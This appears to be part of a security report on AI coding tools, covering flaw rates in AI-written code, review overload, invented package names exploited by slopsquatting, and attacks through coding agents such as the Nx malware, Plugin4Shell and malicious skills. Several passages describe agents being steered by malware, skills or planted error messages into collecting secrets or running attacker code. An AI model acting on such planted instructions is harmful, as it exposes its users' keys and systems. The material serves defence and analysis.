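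Hanqing Zhao of the Georgia Tech group told The Register (*Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*) that the count, then 74, was a lower bound and that the code in the other cases was not necessarily human-written. He estimated the true number at five to ten times what the group could detect. His example was OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent with more than 300 security advisories. Its developers appear to have relied heavily on AI, but the group could confirm only about 20 cases because most traces of the tools were gone. He extrapolated this estimate from projects like OpenClaw, which may not be typical.

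The monthly count rose from 6 in January 2026 to 15 in February and at least 35 in March, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*. Developers may have used the tools more, or more of the tools may have begun to label the code they write, so the rise doesn't show that the tools got worse. Sun and colleagues cite a statement by Google that agents generate 75 percent of its new code. At a company like that, most new flaws would come from AI even if agents introduced somewhat fewer flaws per line than people. The Georgia Tech group would need to know how much AI-written code there is to calculate its flaw rate, and how much human-written code there is to compare the two.

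The count shows that some flaws from AI tools get through, but not whether someone read the code and missed the problem or nobody read it. The difference matters in practice because the first case calls for better review and the second for any review at all.

### Why review may not keep up

Even if agents wrote code as secure as people's, they could overwhelm the people who check it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company's developers submit 1,000 changes a month, 10 percent of them have a security flaw, and reviewers catch 70 percent of the flawed ones. Of the 100 flawed changes, 30 get through review. The company then adopts coding agents, which submit 5,000 changes a month with the same share of flaws. The reviewers now have a fifth of the time for each change and catch only half of the flawed ones, so 250 of the 500 flawed changes get through.

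More than eight times as many flawed changes escape review as before, although the code is no worse. If the reviewers had kept up their old catch rate, 150 would have escaped, so the rest of the increase comes from hurried reading. To get back to 30, either the reviewers would have to catch 94 percent of the flawed changes or the agents would have to make flawed changes only 1.2 percent of the time. A company that hired five times as many developers would face the same number of changes, but it would also have more people to review them.

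The company might reply that it now gets five times as much work done, while the share of changes with an undetected flaw has risen only from 3 to 5 percent. That may be a fair view for a firm that makes many small, separate programs, but it is less reassuring for a single product, where an attacker can choose among all the flaws.

Villa's *What NIST should know when updating the SSDF for AI* collects some evidence suggesting that the drop in the catch rate is realistic. Villa is a vice president at Sonar, which makes tools for checking code. He cites Microsoft research reporting that review quality falls sharply once a change touches more than about 20 files, and he maintains that changes by agents routinely exceed this tenfold. He also cites a three- to fivefold increase in lines added per project where developers use agents, and reports that 38 percent of developers find AI-written code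 more work to review than human code.

Some of these figures support his point better than others. For instance, Villa reports that changes by language models alter 14 times as much code as those by "traditional tools", which isn't a comparison with human developers. Also, not every job for an agent involves hundreds of files. In the collection by Zhao and colleagues, the correct version of a feature averages 175 lines in about two files. The largest tasks that Wu and colleagues set, which involve rebuilding part of a project, average 4,120 lines in about 14 files. Researchers chose those tasks partly for their manageable size, so real changes may well be larger. Still, these averages suggest that a company could avoid much of the problem by having agents submit one feature at a time, although this would limit only the size of each change and not the number of changes.

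A survey by Sonar challenges NIST's assumption more directly. Villa reports that 96 percent of developers do not fully trust AI-written code, but only 48 percent always check it before committing it (adding it to the project's record of changes). A colleague may still review the code later, but if the author has not checked it, that colleague is the first person to examine it rather than the second.

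### Sonar's proposal for the SSDF

Villa wants NIST to make two of the SSDF's practices mandatory whenever AI writes the code: review or analysis of the code (PW.7) and testing of the running program (PW.8). His main argument is that a model may answer the same request differently on different days. He argues that it therefore cannot reliably check its own output, so a separate tool that always gives the same result for the same code should do so. He would allow AI review to supplement this check but not replace it. Villa also proposes changing the practice on secure coding (PW.5), which is written for developers who can take a training course. A firm using an agent would instead supply its security rules with each task.

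Sonar would profit from such a requirement. Its product SonarQube analyses code automatically and consistently, much as Villa recommends, and he ends by presenting the company's own framework as an example. His figure of about 1,200 security issues per million lines of code from unchecked models is also hard to interpret, because he gives no figure for human code and such a count includes whatever the analysis flags.

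Automated code analysers are consistent, but they produce false alarms and miss whole classes of flaw, so Vero and colleagues decided against using them to score their benchmark. An analyser is good at spotting a database command that a program builds unsafely. It can't detect that a program wrongly shows a doctor's private notes to a receptionist unless someone has written down the rule against it. The agents in Wu and colleagues' tests hardly ever avoided this kind of flaw. A firm that bought an analyser and then cut back on human review could end up worse off.

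The case for independent checking is stronger than for any particular tool. Sonar found no correlation between passing ordinary tests and security in more than 4,400 pieces of AI-written code. The benchmarks, which have no connection with SonarQube, also contain many programs that work but are vulnerable. Requiring at least one independent check before release, instead of leaving the choice to each organization, would be a modest change. Villa would limit the requirement to AI-written code, but firms that cannot tell which lines a model wrote would find it simpler to check everything.

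### AI as a reviewer

Villa may underrate AI as a reviewer. When Sun and colleagues showed agents their own vulnerable code and asked them to look for bugs, the agents identified the flaw in 69.9 percent of cases. Asking for a separate review is therefore worthwhile even if the same model wrote the code. However, the figure covers only code known to be vulnerable, so it doesn't measure how often agents raise false alarms about sound code. A human reviewer who gets many false alarms may start to ignore them.

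Using a different model as the reviewer could help further. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, the best single agent produced working and secure code for 113 of the 450 tasks. At least one of the six agents did so for 198 tasks, and none did for the other 252. A company could not get the full benefit of using all six agents, because it would first have to recognize which versions were secure.

AI reviewers are also cheap. Vals AI's *CyberBench v1.1* (2026) ranks models on finding and patching security bugs, and the top score on 5 November was 80.36 percent. GPT-6 Luna scored 76.25 percent at a cost of $0.13 per test. If the company with 5,000 changes a month could check each one for about that much, it would spend $650 a month. If the model caught 70 percent of the flaws that people had missed, the number escaping would fall from 250 to 75. This is optimistic, because the model and the people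 might miss the same flaws. Still, a company can expand AI review as fast as its agents write code, which it can't do with human review.

### Machine-checked proofs for 123 libraries

Any reviewer, human or AI, can overlook something. In formal verification, a programmer instead proves mathematically that a program has a certain property, and a small, trusted program checks every step of the proof. This has historically taken years of expert effort, which made it impractical for most software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) described a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries.

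The project built on existing fuzz tests, in which a small test program feeds a library huge numbers of odd or damaged inputs to see whether any makes it crash. Even billions of attempts cover only a tiny part of what an attacker could send. The team turned the tests into precise statements about every possible input, and Claude proved them. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that 239 compiled test programs finish normally, without a crash or a memory error, on any input under 64 megabytes.

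*Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site OpenNET, reports that the proofs run to about 180 million lines. A program checks them, so no person has to read them. Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a memory error in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. Some of the bugs had gone unnoticed for years, which shows that human code contains serious flaws too, even in heavily tested libraries.

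The proofs cover only the parts of each library that the test programs use, so a product that calls other functions gets no guarantee for those. They also cover only code compiled for RISC-V, a family of processors much less common than the x86 chips in most PCs and servers. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, notes that x86 is considerably harder to describe mathematically. But his announcement, eight days after Anthropic's, presented a proof covering a complete Linux program on x86, which he believes is the first of its kind. The restriction to RISC-V may therefore not last long.

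A checked proof also holds only for the model of the machine and the description of correct behaviour that went into it, as Tolmach and Klaus (2026) point out in *The proof is in the spec*. Tolmach and Klaus, who both work at a company that sells formal verification, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficult part becomes deciding what to prove. "The program never crashes" is easy to state and means the same for every library. But a program that never crashes may still show a patient someone else's medical record. To rule that out by proof, the dental firm would have to write down exactly who may see which records under which circumstances, and update those rules as the clinics' needs change.

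## Software packages that AI models invent

Reviewing a model's code does not protect a firm from the packages the model recommends, which can run as soon as someone installs them. Sometimes the model recommends a package that doesn't exist. If an attacker publishes a package under the invented name, the next person who follows the same advice installs the attacker's code.

### From a name to running code

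A package manager is a program that finds, downloads and installs packages. Python programmers mostly use pip, which fetches packages from a public registry called PyPI. JavaScript programmers often use npm, which has a registry of the same name. When a developer types "pip install" and a package name, pip looks up that exact name and installs the package, along with any others it depends on. A package can include code that runs during installation, for example to adapt the package to the computer. This code usually has the same access as the developer, so a malicious package can copy passwords and keys before anyone uses it.

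A package manager can't check whether the package under a name is the one the developer intended. According to *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026), anyone with an email address can claim an unused name on PyPI or npm, and neither registry reviews first-time uploads. Attackers have long used this for typosquatting, in which they register misspellings of popular names and wait for someone to make a typo.

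The model makes the error when it invents a package. An attacker can ask a model thousands of ordinary programming questions, note which recommended packages do not exist, and register the names that come up most often. The attacker needs no contact with the victims and only the access to the model that any customer has. Churilov's survey of five models cost about $1,160. Socket, a security company, credits Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation with naming the attack "slopsquatting", from "slop", a word for poor AI output.

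### The study by Spracklen and colleagues

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) conducted the first large study, *We Have a Package for You!*, and presented it at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. They tested three commercial GPT models and 13 open ones, including versions of CodeLlama, DeepSeek and Mistral. Half of the prompts were questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers help each other. A language model wrote the other half from descriptions of popular packages. The 16 models produced 576,000 Python and JavaScript code samples.

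It can be hard to tell from code which packages it needs. For instance, a Python program that contains the line "import cv2" needs a package called opencv-python. The researchers therefore collected any install commands in the output and asked each model which packages its code required and which ones it would use for the original task. They compared the answers with complete lists of the package names on PyPI and npm from 10 January 2024, and counted a name as invented if it was missing.

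Of 2.23 million recommended packages, 19.7 percent did not exist. The average was 5.2 percent for commercial models and 21.7 percent for open ones. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, at 3.59 percent, and the lowest rate among open models was 13.63 percent. Spracklen and colleagues call their rates a lower bound because attackers may already have registered some invented names, which would then count as real. But Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, note that modules that come with Python are not on PyPI. Wrongly counting these modules as invented raised the Python rate in their own tests by 7.6 percentage points under default settings, so the older figures may be too high.

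An attacker benefits most from names that recur. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had led to an invented package and ran each one ten more times. The same name came back all ten times in 43 percent of cases and never in 39 percent. Of the distinct invented names, 81 percent each came from only one model. A spelling check would have missed most of the invented Python names, since only 13.4 percent were within two characters of a real one.

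The researchers also tried to make two of the open models invent fewer packages:

| Method | DeepSeek 6.7B: invented packages | CodeLlama 7B: invented packages |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 16.14% | 26.28% |
| Adding relevant real packages to the prompt | 12.24% | 13.40% |
| Asking the model to check its own answer | 13.04% | 25.51% |
| Further training on answers without invented packages | 2.66% | 10.27% |
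| All three together | 2.40% | 9.32% |

Further training worked best but made the models worse at programming. DeepSeek's score on HumanEval, a standard set of small programming problems, fell from 51.4 to 25.3 percent, and CodeLlama's fell from 19.6 to 16.4 percent. Developers are unlikely to accept a model that solves half as many problems to avoid an error that other controls can catch.

### Newer models and agents that can search

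Churilov gave the same prompts to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. In November 2026 he rechecked the names, this time against the live registries, and removed module names that he had mistaken for packages. The corrected rates run from 3.63 percent for Haiku, about the same as GPT-4 Turbo's rate two years earlier, to 5.02 percent for GPT-5.4-mini. DeepSeek, the only open model, is no longer an outlier. All five models invented the same 104 names, so an attacker could reach customers of several companies by registering just one of them.

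Small open models, which people can run on their own computers, still do much worse. Djire and colleagues tested eight of them, which invented between 16 and 48 percent of the packages they recommended.

Suppose a project adds 20 packages on the advice of one of Churilov's models. If each has a 3.63 percent chance of not existing, the chance of at least one invented name is 1 − (1 − 0.0363)^20, or about 52 percent. At 5.02 percent, it is about 64 percent. The calculation assumes that one invented name doesn't change the chance of another. In practice, invented names probably cluster, because a model that knows little about a subject may get several names wrong in one answer. Fewer projects would then receive any invented names, but those projects would receive more of them. The chance also depends on the subject. On the Stack Overflow questions alone, the combined rates were 2.28 percent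 for older questions and 3.10 percent for recent ones, which would lower the chance to about 37 and 47 percent, respectively.

These rates are for models answering from memory, and agents that can search may do better. In a small test described in TrendAI's *Slopsquatting*, coding agents with web search invented about half as many packages as plain models. An agent connected to live registry data invented the fewest, but still some.

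An agent's accuracy depends heavily on whether it searches the web. In *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) asked agents to download code repositories by name, without naming the owners. When Cursor CLI searched first, it got the address right 93.4 percent of the time. Without a search it was wrong 99.1 percent of the time, and it skipped the search in 32 percent of the runs that produced an address. The repositories were mostly recent, and guessing an owner may be harder than recalling a package name, so the error rate for packages is probably lower. Still, the result suggests that a firm should make the search compulsory instead of leaving it to the agent. Asking the model whether a name is real is a poor substitute. In *We Have a Package for You!*, three of four models recognized their own invented packages more than 75 percent of the time, but *Skills That Don't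 Exist* (2026) reports 51 percent balanced accuracy for names of agent add-ons, about what guessing would achieve.

### Demonstrations and attacks

The best-known cases are demonstrations by researchers. Bar Lanyado noticed that models kept recommending a package called huggingface-cli, which did not exist, and published a harmless one under that name. Willison recounts in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* that it had 30,000 downloads in three months. Download counts can include automated copying by other services, so the number of people who followed a model's advice may be much smaller.

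In January 2026, Charlie Eriksen of the security company Aikido found an invented package, react-codeshift, in a set of instructions for coding agents. The name combines two real tools, jscodeshift and react-codemod. Aikido believes that a model wrote the instructions and nobody tested them. Other people copied them, and the name had spread to 237 repositories without any attacker's help by the time Eriksen found it. He registered the name himself so that attackers couldn't, and the package continued to get a couple of downloads a day, which Aikido attributes to agents following the instructions.

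Another demonstration used llms.txt files, which companies publish to help AI agents read their websites. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reports that researchers found unclaimed names in these files on 120 domains. The News International's *AI coding agents can be tricked in under an hour, researchers find* (2026) reports that the researchers registered one of the names and that a Fortune 500 company's agent contacted their server within an hour. The agent followed documentation that already contained the name, so the fault lay with whoever published the documentation.

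Evidence of real attacks is more limited. The npm package unused-imports was malicious, and DZone's *Slopsquatting supply chain attack* describes it as a trap for people looking for the real eslint-plugin-unused-imports. It still had about 233 downloads a week in early 2026, after npm had placed it under a security hold (Xygeni's *Slopsquatting Attacks*). People could make this mistake without a model, so it is unclear how many of the downloads were due to AI. *Nearly one in five packages an AI names do not exist* (Churchill, 2026) describes a clearer case at the software firm Softjourn, where a coding agent recommended an invented package that an attacker had already registered and filled with malware. The firm requires a manual check of every package an AI recommends, and the engineer stopped after seeing that the repository was a few days old and had almost no downloads. Churchill does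 not name the package, which makes the story hard to confirm.

Churilov provides the best estimate of how often anyone registers these names. Of 2,282 invented names, 25 had an owner about six months later, and at least one of those packages contained malware. He had accidentally published the list of names that all five models invented, but those names attracted no more registrations than the others. Together, his figures imply that roughly one in a hundred projects that add 20 recommended packages would receive an invented name that somebody registers within six months. This may be too optimistic, because it assumes that people are no more likely to register common invented names than rare ones. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had carried malware before the registries removed it.

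Attackers can also steer models toward packages that exist, and a control that looks only for invented names would miss these attacks. *幽靈依賴* (張, 2026), an article on a Taiwanese news site, describes PromptMink, a campaign by a group linked to North Korea. The group published working packages with documentation written to make models recommend them, and hid malware in the packages' dependencies. *Trust Me, Import This* (2026) shows that malicious plugins can also steer an agent's choice of package.

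### Comparing the remedies

Training has improved since the attempt by Spracklen and colleagues. *LLM Ghostbusters* (2026) describes a method that finds the packages a model invents and trains it not to produce them. The method cut the rate of invented packages by 88 percent while preserving scores on programming tests. If it worked equally well on Churilov's five models, the chance of an invented name among 20 packages would fall to between 8 and 11 percent. However, the method uses the registry to decide which names are real, so it accepts malicious packages that are already registered. It also requires retraining the model, which most firms that rent one from a vendor cannot do.

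Supplying real package names at the time of the request needs no retraining. Djire and colleagues found that it lowered the average rate for their small models from 29.7 to 18.1 percent, but worsened the results for JavaScript in seven of the eight models.

Checking that a package exists is the most common advice, but it gives the least protection. A package that an attacker has registered passes the check, and installing an unregistered one fails anyway. The check does keep unclaimed names out of shared files, where they could become dangerous later, as react-codeshift nearly did. For *Slopsquatting* (2026), Schipper looked up four names that a recent paper had given as examples of invented packages, and all four were on PyPI. A model may suggest one of them, tabula, to a developer who needs tabula-py to extract tables from PDF files, but tabula formats plain-text tables and had its last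 release in 2012.

A better check is to look at who maintains the package. *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) describes a detector that flagged 179 recommendations by small models as suspicious, half of which were for packages that existed. The detector relied mostly on the number of maintainers and on whether the package linked to a GitHub page. An attacker who knew this could add a second maintainer and a link in a few minutes, so these signs are more useful for deciding which packages to investigate than for proving that a package is safe.

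An approved-package list blocks any package that nobody at the firm has accepted. It stops a package with an invented name even if the attacker has made it look respectable, provided that whoever approves new entries does not simply trust the model as well. Spracklen and colleagues consider such lists blunt because they need constant updating. This is a serious drawback for a research team that tries new tools every day, but a much smaller one for the dental firm, which might add a package once a month.

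The list should also specify where each package comes from. Nesbitt (2025), in *slopsquatting meets dependency confusion*, describes how the researcher Birsan registered companies' internal package names on public registries with high version numbers, and the companies' systems installed his versions. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) found that agents install from untrusted registries "almost unconditionally". The firm should therefore enforce the list outside the model, in its package manager or in a program that inspects each install command. *YUL* (2026) describes one such program, by Bagmar and Saraf, which blocked 10 of 11 attack scenarios.

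A waiting period is cheaper to run. The firm refuses any package published in, say, the last two weeks, which gives others time to discover malware. This works against the many attackers who publish packages in large numbers and accept that registries will soon remove them (Xygeni's *Slopsquatting*). It would have stopped the package at Softjourn. But a patient attacker can register a name and wait, or publish a clean version first and add the malware later, as 張 reports of another North Korean group. The waiting period should therefore apply to new versions as well as new packages, except for urgent security fixes.

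### Why a vulnerability scan can miss a malicious package

Most firms already scan their dependencies for known vulnerabilities by comparing each package's name and version with a database of reported flaws. This catches agents choosing versions with known flaws, which is a different mistake from inventing packages. Singla, Çakar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*, studied 117,062 dependency changes by agents and people and found that agents chose versions with publicly known vulnerabilities 2.46 percent of the time.

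A package that an attacker registered yesterday has no entry in the database, so the scanner reports nothing. The package may not contain a vulnerability in the usual sense, since its code does what its author intended. Some databases also list malicious packages, but only after someone has discovered them.

The scan may also come too late. If it runs in the build pipeline, the developer or agent has usually already installed the package on a laptop, where any malicious installation code has run. TrendAI recommends installing AI-suggested packages in a disposable environment that can reach only approved registries. If the firm also keeps its keys out of that environment, malicious installation code has little to steal and nowhere to send it. But some malware waits until the finished program runs, and these precautions would not stop it from reaching the clinics.

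## Attacks through coding agents on developers' machines

Keeping keys away from a new package is harder when a coding agent works on the same laptop, because the agent needs some of those keys itself. According to Adversa AI's *Claude Code Agent Security Risks*, Anthropic's Claude Code can run commands on its user's computer, read and edit files, manage code repositories and fetch web pages. It also takes instructions from project files and connected programs. An attacker who controls the agent or a file it reads may not need to break into anything else.

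### Why an agent has its user's authority

What a program may do on a computer depends largely on which user's account started it. When one of the dental firm's developers starts a coding agent, the agent runs under that developer's account and can open every file the developer can. These may include the source code, the settings files in which many tools store passwords, and the key that lets the laptop change the firm's repository. If the agent uses that key to make a change, the repository logs it under the developer's name.

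Developers let coding agents run under the developers' own accounts because an agent with a separate account would stop with an error whenever it needed access that nobody had granted. NIST's 2024 profile contains no specific advice for firms on how much of this access to remove.

Add-ons give code and text from strangers the same access. A skill is a set of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that prepares an agent for a particular job. A plugin packages skills with other components, such as servers that connect the agent to outside tools. GitHub's *Agent Plugins 1.0 in VS Code, Copilot CLI, and the Copilot app* (2026) announced a shared format, backed by Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon's cloud division and others, that lets one plugin work in many companies' agents. Red Hat (2026), writing about plugins for Claude Code, warns that every component inherits all the user's permissions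 and that none runs in a sandbox, an environment that limits what a program can reach. A malicious plugin therefore starts with access that an ordinary intruder would first have to gain.

### The Nx compromise of August 2025

Nx is a set of tools for building and testing large software projects, with about 6 million installs a week. On 26 August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of several Nx packages on npm. Installing one of them ran a script that searched the computer for secrets and tried to get AI tools already on the machine to help. According to Wiz's *s1ngularity*, the tools included Claude, Gemini and Q, and the script looked for cryptocurrency wallets, keys for logging in to other computers, and access tokens for GitHub and npm. (A token is a string of characters that a program uses as a password.)

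The attackers got in through a flaw unrelated to AI. In *S1ngularity*, Nx's own account of the attack, Strumpflohner traces the flaw to an automated check on the titles of pull requests, which are changes that people propose to a project. The check inserted each title into a command, so anyone could run their own commands by putting them in a title. This is the same mistake as putting a patient's name directly into a database command. The check ran with the project's own permissions even when a stranger had proposed the change, and an old default setting allowed it to alter the repository. GitHub had tightened that default in February 2023, but only for new repositories. The attackers used this access to start Nx's publishing process with an altered script, which stole the token for releasing packages on npm.

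The Nx team had some warning. Safety's *Attack on NPM targets developers using Nx Build Ecosystem* dates the faulty check to the afternoon of 21 August. About six hours later, a security researcher, Adnan Khan, pointed out the problem on social media. The team tried to withdraw the check the next day, but the vulnerable version remained accessible. The attacker stole the token on 24 August and used it two days later to publish the malicious packages, which stayed on npm for about four hours.

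The malware put what it found into new public repositories under the victims' GitHub accounts. TAG Security's *The Nx s1ngularity Attack Leading to Credentials Leak* counts more than 1,400 of these repositories and more than 20,000 files. The repository count is only a rough guide to the number of victims, since one account could hold several repositories. Safety reports that on 28 August attackers began using the stolen GitHub tokens to log in to victims' accounts and make private repositories public. Removing the packages from npm did not protect people whose tokens the attackers already had.

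Some victims had not chosen to install Nx that day. Semgrep's *Security Alert* explains that Nx Console, a code editor extension, fetched the latest version of Nx whenever it started, only to check the version number. The Nx team discovered this more than three hours after it had revoked the stolen token, and released a corrected extension five hours after that.

The malicious Nx releases lacked the signed provenance that genuine releases carried, so the maintainers could tell that the packages had not come from their build pipeline. But npm installed packages without provenance anyway, so its absence did not protect anyone who installed Nx during those four hours.

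### What a refusal could prevent

In the Nx attack, the malware ran under the developer's account and gave the agent its request directly, as the developer would, so this was not an indirect prompt injection. Training a model to give the user's words more weight than a document's does not help here, because the malware's request looks like the user's. The model has to recognize from the request alone that something is wrong. A request to list every file that might hold keys or wallets is suspicious, but a developer removing secrets from a project before publishing it might ask for much the same list.

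If the agent had refused, the attacker could not have used it to judge which files were worth taking, such as a text file called "notes" that contained a password. The theft would still have happened, because the malware also scanned the computer with ordinary code. A better-trained model could have reduced the losses, mainly of secrets stored in unusual places. To prevent the compromise, Nx would have had to fix the check on titles or keep its publishing token away from a process that the repository's contents could alter.

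Other attackers have tried the method since. Pillar Security describes how an attacker took over an open-source project, then published a malicious editor extension designed to make local coding agents collect and send out sensitive information. The attacker spends very little, since the victim has already installed the agent and pays for its use. Model producers therefore have good reason to keep improving refusals, even though a firm can't rely on a model to refuse.

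### Plugin4Shell: pins that nobody checked

A harmless plugin can become malicious after someone reviews it. To guard against this, a marketplace (a catalogue of plugins) can pin a plugin to the version that the reviewer saw. Most plugins come from repositories managed with Git, a program for tracking changes to code. Git gives every saved version of a project, called a commit, a 40-character identifier calculated from its contents. The marketplace records the identifier of the reviewed commit, and the agent should install only that commit.

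AIR Security's *Plugin4Shell*, published on 17 September 2026, reported that four coding agents (Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI) requested the pinned commit but never verified that they had received it. Constantin (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, explains that Git lets people give branches, which are separate lines of work, almost any name. If a name matches both a branch and a commit, Git silently chooses the branch. Someone who controlled a plugin's repository could therefore name a branch with the reviewed commit's identifier and put different code there. The agent would install that code and report that it had installed the pinned version. Gemini CLI's variant of the flaw involved a different name.

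The attacker has to control the plugin's repository, but not the marketplace. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) gives three ways an attacker could get that control: the author turns malicious, someone steals a maintainer's account, or the repository changes hands. This is realistic, since AIR Security says that in earlier research it took over the repositories behind 925 skills, which 134,000 agents were using.

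Automatic updates made the flaw worse. *Plugin4Shell* (Sakis, 2026) describes an attack in which a plugin's owner submits a clean plugin, waits for users to install it and later releases a harmless update. The owner creates the misleading branch only after the marketplace has approved and pinned the update. Claude Code and Codex update plugins automatically by default, so they would fetch the malicious code without any action by the user. The reviewer could not have caught this because the branch did not exist during the review.

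GitHub does not allow branch names that look like commit identifiers, so the main version of the attack needed a plugin hosted elsewhere, such as on Bitbucket or a company's own server. Sakis concludes that plugins on GitHub are protected, but AIR Security says this rule does not stop the variant that affects Gemini CLI. Nobody had reported a real attack by 21 September, so AIR's headline figure of "millions of agents affected" is an estimate of how many were exposed, not how many were attacked. AIR sells a marketplace and a filter for agent add-ons, and says that neither was vulnerable, so it gains from making the flaw sound alarming. But OpenAI's public changelog for Codex includes the missing check, which confirms the central finding for that agent.

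AIR told all four vendors in June. Digital Matters compared its account of their responses with the vendors' own pages in late September:

| Agent | Vendor's response | Fixed version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Anthropic confirmed its fix to AIR on 17 June, but the release notes do not mention it | 2.1.179 |
| Codex | OpenAI listed the new check in its public changelog, and AIR verified the fix on 12 August | 0.146.0 |
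| GitHub Copilot | GitHub replied only that its site blocks such branch names | None reported |
| Gemini CLI | Google confirmed on 4 August that it would not patch the product, which it was retiring | None planned |

The fix is for the agent to compare the identifier of what it received with the pinned identifier after fetching a plugin, and to stop if they differ. Constantin describes this check as one line of code. Anthropic fixed the flaw fastest but told its customers the least about it. A firm that had frozen Claude Code at an older version and relied on the release notes to decide when to update would have had no reason to update promptly.

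GitHub's reply is the least satisfactory, because Copilot also accepts plugins from other sites. According to GitHub's own documentation, moving a branch does not affect a pinned installation, so customers had good reason to rely on the pin.

A better-trained model would not have fixed this vulnerability, because the installer is ordinary software that fetches the plugin before the model reads any of it. A well-trained model might still refuse malicious instructions in the plugin's skills, but a program in the plugin can run without the model's involvement. Testing the model, protecting its weights and recording its training data would not have revealed the fault, but a conventional test could have, by giving the installer the wrong code and checking that the installer rejected it.

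Similar faults keep appearing in the software around models. The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) reports eight flaws across seven coding agents, with four still unpatched at publication. Git keeps a settings file with each copy of a project, and some settings name programs for Git to run. A developer who receives a whole project folder from someone else may receive that person's settings too. If a coding agent then uses Git in that folder, even to look up recent changes, it can start the attacker's program.

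### Steering an agent through what it reads

Attackers can also exploit the decisions a coding agent's model makes. In June 2026, researchers at 0DIN, a security group at Mozilla, demonstrated this with a repository that contained no malicious code. Falcon Internet's *Clean GitHub Repos Are Tricking AI Coding Agents Into Running Malware* (2026) reports that a developer who used Claude Code, Cursor, GitHub Copilot or Gemini CLI on the repository could inadvertently give an attacker remote control of the computer, with all the developer's permissions. Falcon Internet attributes this to how agents recover from errors, not to a bug in one product.

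Suppose the dental firm's developer asks an agent to get an unfamiliar calendar program running. A set-up step fails, so the agent reads the error message and tries to supply whatever is missing. Usually the developer wants this. But a stranger wrote the program and may have written the error message too, so any fix it suggests deserves no more trust than an instruction in a bug report. Scanning the repository beforehand would not find the harmful code, because it arrives only when the agent tries to fix the error.

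Better training could help by teaching models to be wary of fixes that download and run unknown code, but many legitimate installers do the same thing. An agent that refused them all would fail at much ordinary set-up work, and its users would probably look for a way to turn the refusals off.

Agents differ in how easily skills can mislead them. *Malicious Skill Files and the Agent Plugins Supply Chain* (2026) describes an experiment by Yang and colleagues with 2,826 malicious skill files. The attacks succeeded about 96 percent of the time on Gemini CLI and between 71.6 and 74 percent on Qwen Code. The two products use different models and different surrounding software, and either or both could explain the gap. Even the lower rate is too high for a firm to let its developers install skills from strangers and rely on the agent to ignore the malicious ones.

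Malicious skills seem to be rare. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) cites an analysis of nearly 100,000 skills that confirmed 157 as malicious, or fewer than one in 600. It also cites the security company Snyk, which found a critical problem in 13.4 percent of the skills it examined, but that figure includes mistakes such as exposed passwords as well as malware. Neither figure measures how many people install these skills, and one popular skill can affect more people than a hundred obscure ones. AIR Security says that a malicious skill it built as a test spread to more than 26,000 agents.

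An attack on one developer's agent can spread far beyond that developer's machine. According to Trent, the security company Mandiant reported in September 2026 that an attacker had taken over a developer's active session with a coding assistant at a software company. The assistant recommended a poisoned package containing malware that stole access tokens and source code. The attacker then released a worm, a program that copies itself. It reached about 100 of the company's internal repositories and poisoned one of the company's own packages, which caused a further infection.

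### Isolation

The most general protection is to run the agent in a container or virtual machine that holds only one project's files and no long-lived keys. This limits the harm from a misleading error message, a bad skill or a swapped plugin, as long as the plugin's programs also run inside it. The Codex release that followed the Plugin4Shell fix strengthened plugin isolation and made Codex deny network access if an update to its security policy fails.

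To protect against the Nx malware, the firm would have had to move package installation and the editor's extensions into the closed environment along with the agent. If a developer installed Nx in the usual way, or the editor extension installed it, the malicious script ran outside the agent's sandbox, on the same machine as the developer's keys.

Restricting the network would have left another gap. Many firms would let a development environment contact only a few approved sites, but those would almost certainly include GitHub, where the Nx malware sent the data it stole. To close this gap, a firm would also need to keep GitHub tokens that can create public repositories out of the environment.

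Temporary environments also make it easier to remove malware. Trent reports that some malware adds itself to the settings of coding tools, so that it runs at the start of every session even after the developer has removed the infected package. If the firm deletes the environment after each job and starts the next job from a clean copy, it deletes the altered settings too.

### Approval prompts

Many agents can ask for permission before they run a command. In the 0DIN demonstration, a permission prompt would have given an attentive developer a chance to stop the attack. Such prompts would not stop a plugin update that installs without asking. They also offer weak protection against malware like that in the Nx packages, because some agents can be started with the prompts turned off, and malware running under the developer's account can start them that way.

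Permission prompts also wear people out. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agent asks a developer for permission 100 times a day, or 22,000 times over 220 working days, and that two of those requests are harmful. A developer who approves everything without reading it is right more than 99.99 percent of the time, and gets more work done than a colleague who reads every request. Few people would stay alert for a year under those conditions.

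Fewer than half of developers in Sonar's survey always checked AI-written code, which suggests the same conclusion, although checking code is a different task from approving commands. Developers may be more careful with approval prompts, because a command takes less time to read than a program. But a short command can be harder to judge, because a request to run a project's set-up script looks the same whether the script is safe or malicious.

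A firm can make approval prompts more effective by using fewer of them. If the agent runs in a closed environment, it can read the project's files and run tests without asking, and the developer sees a prompt only when the agent tries to contact a new website, use a key or publish something. Five such requests a day are much easier to read than a hundred, and each is more likely to matter.

### Restricted credentials

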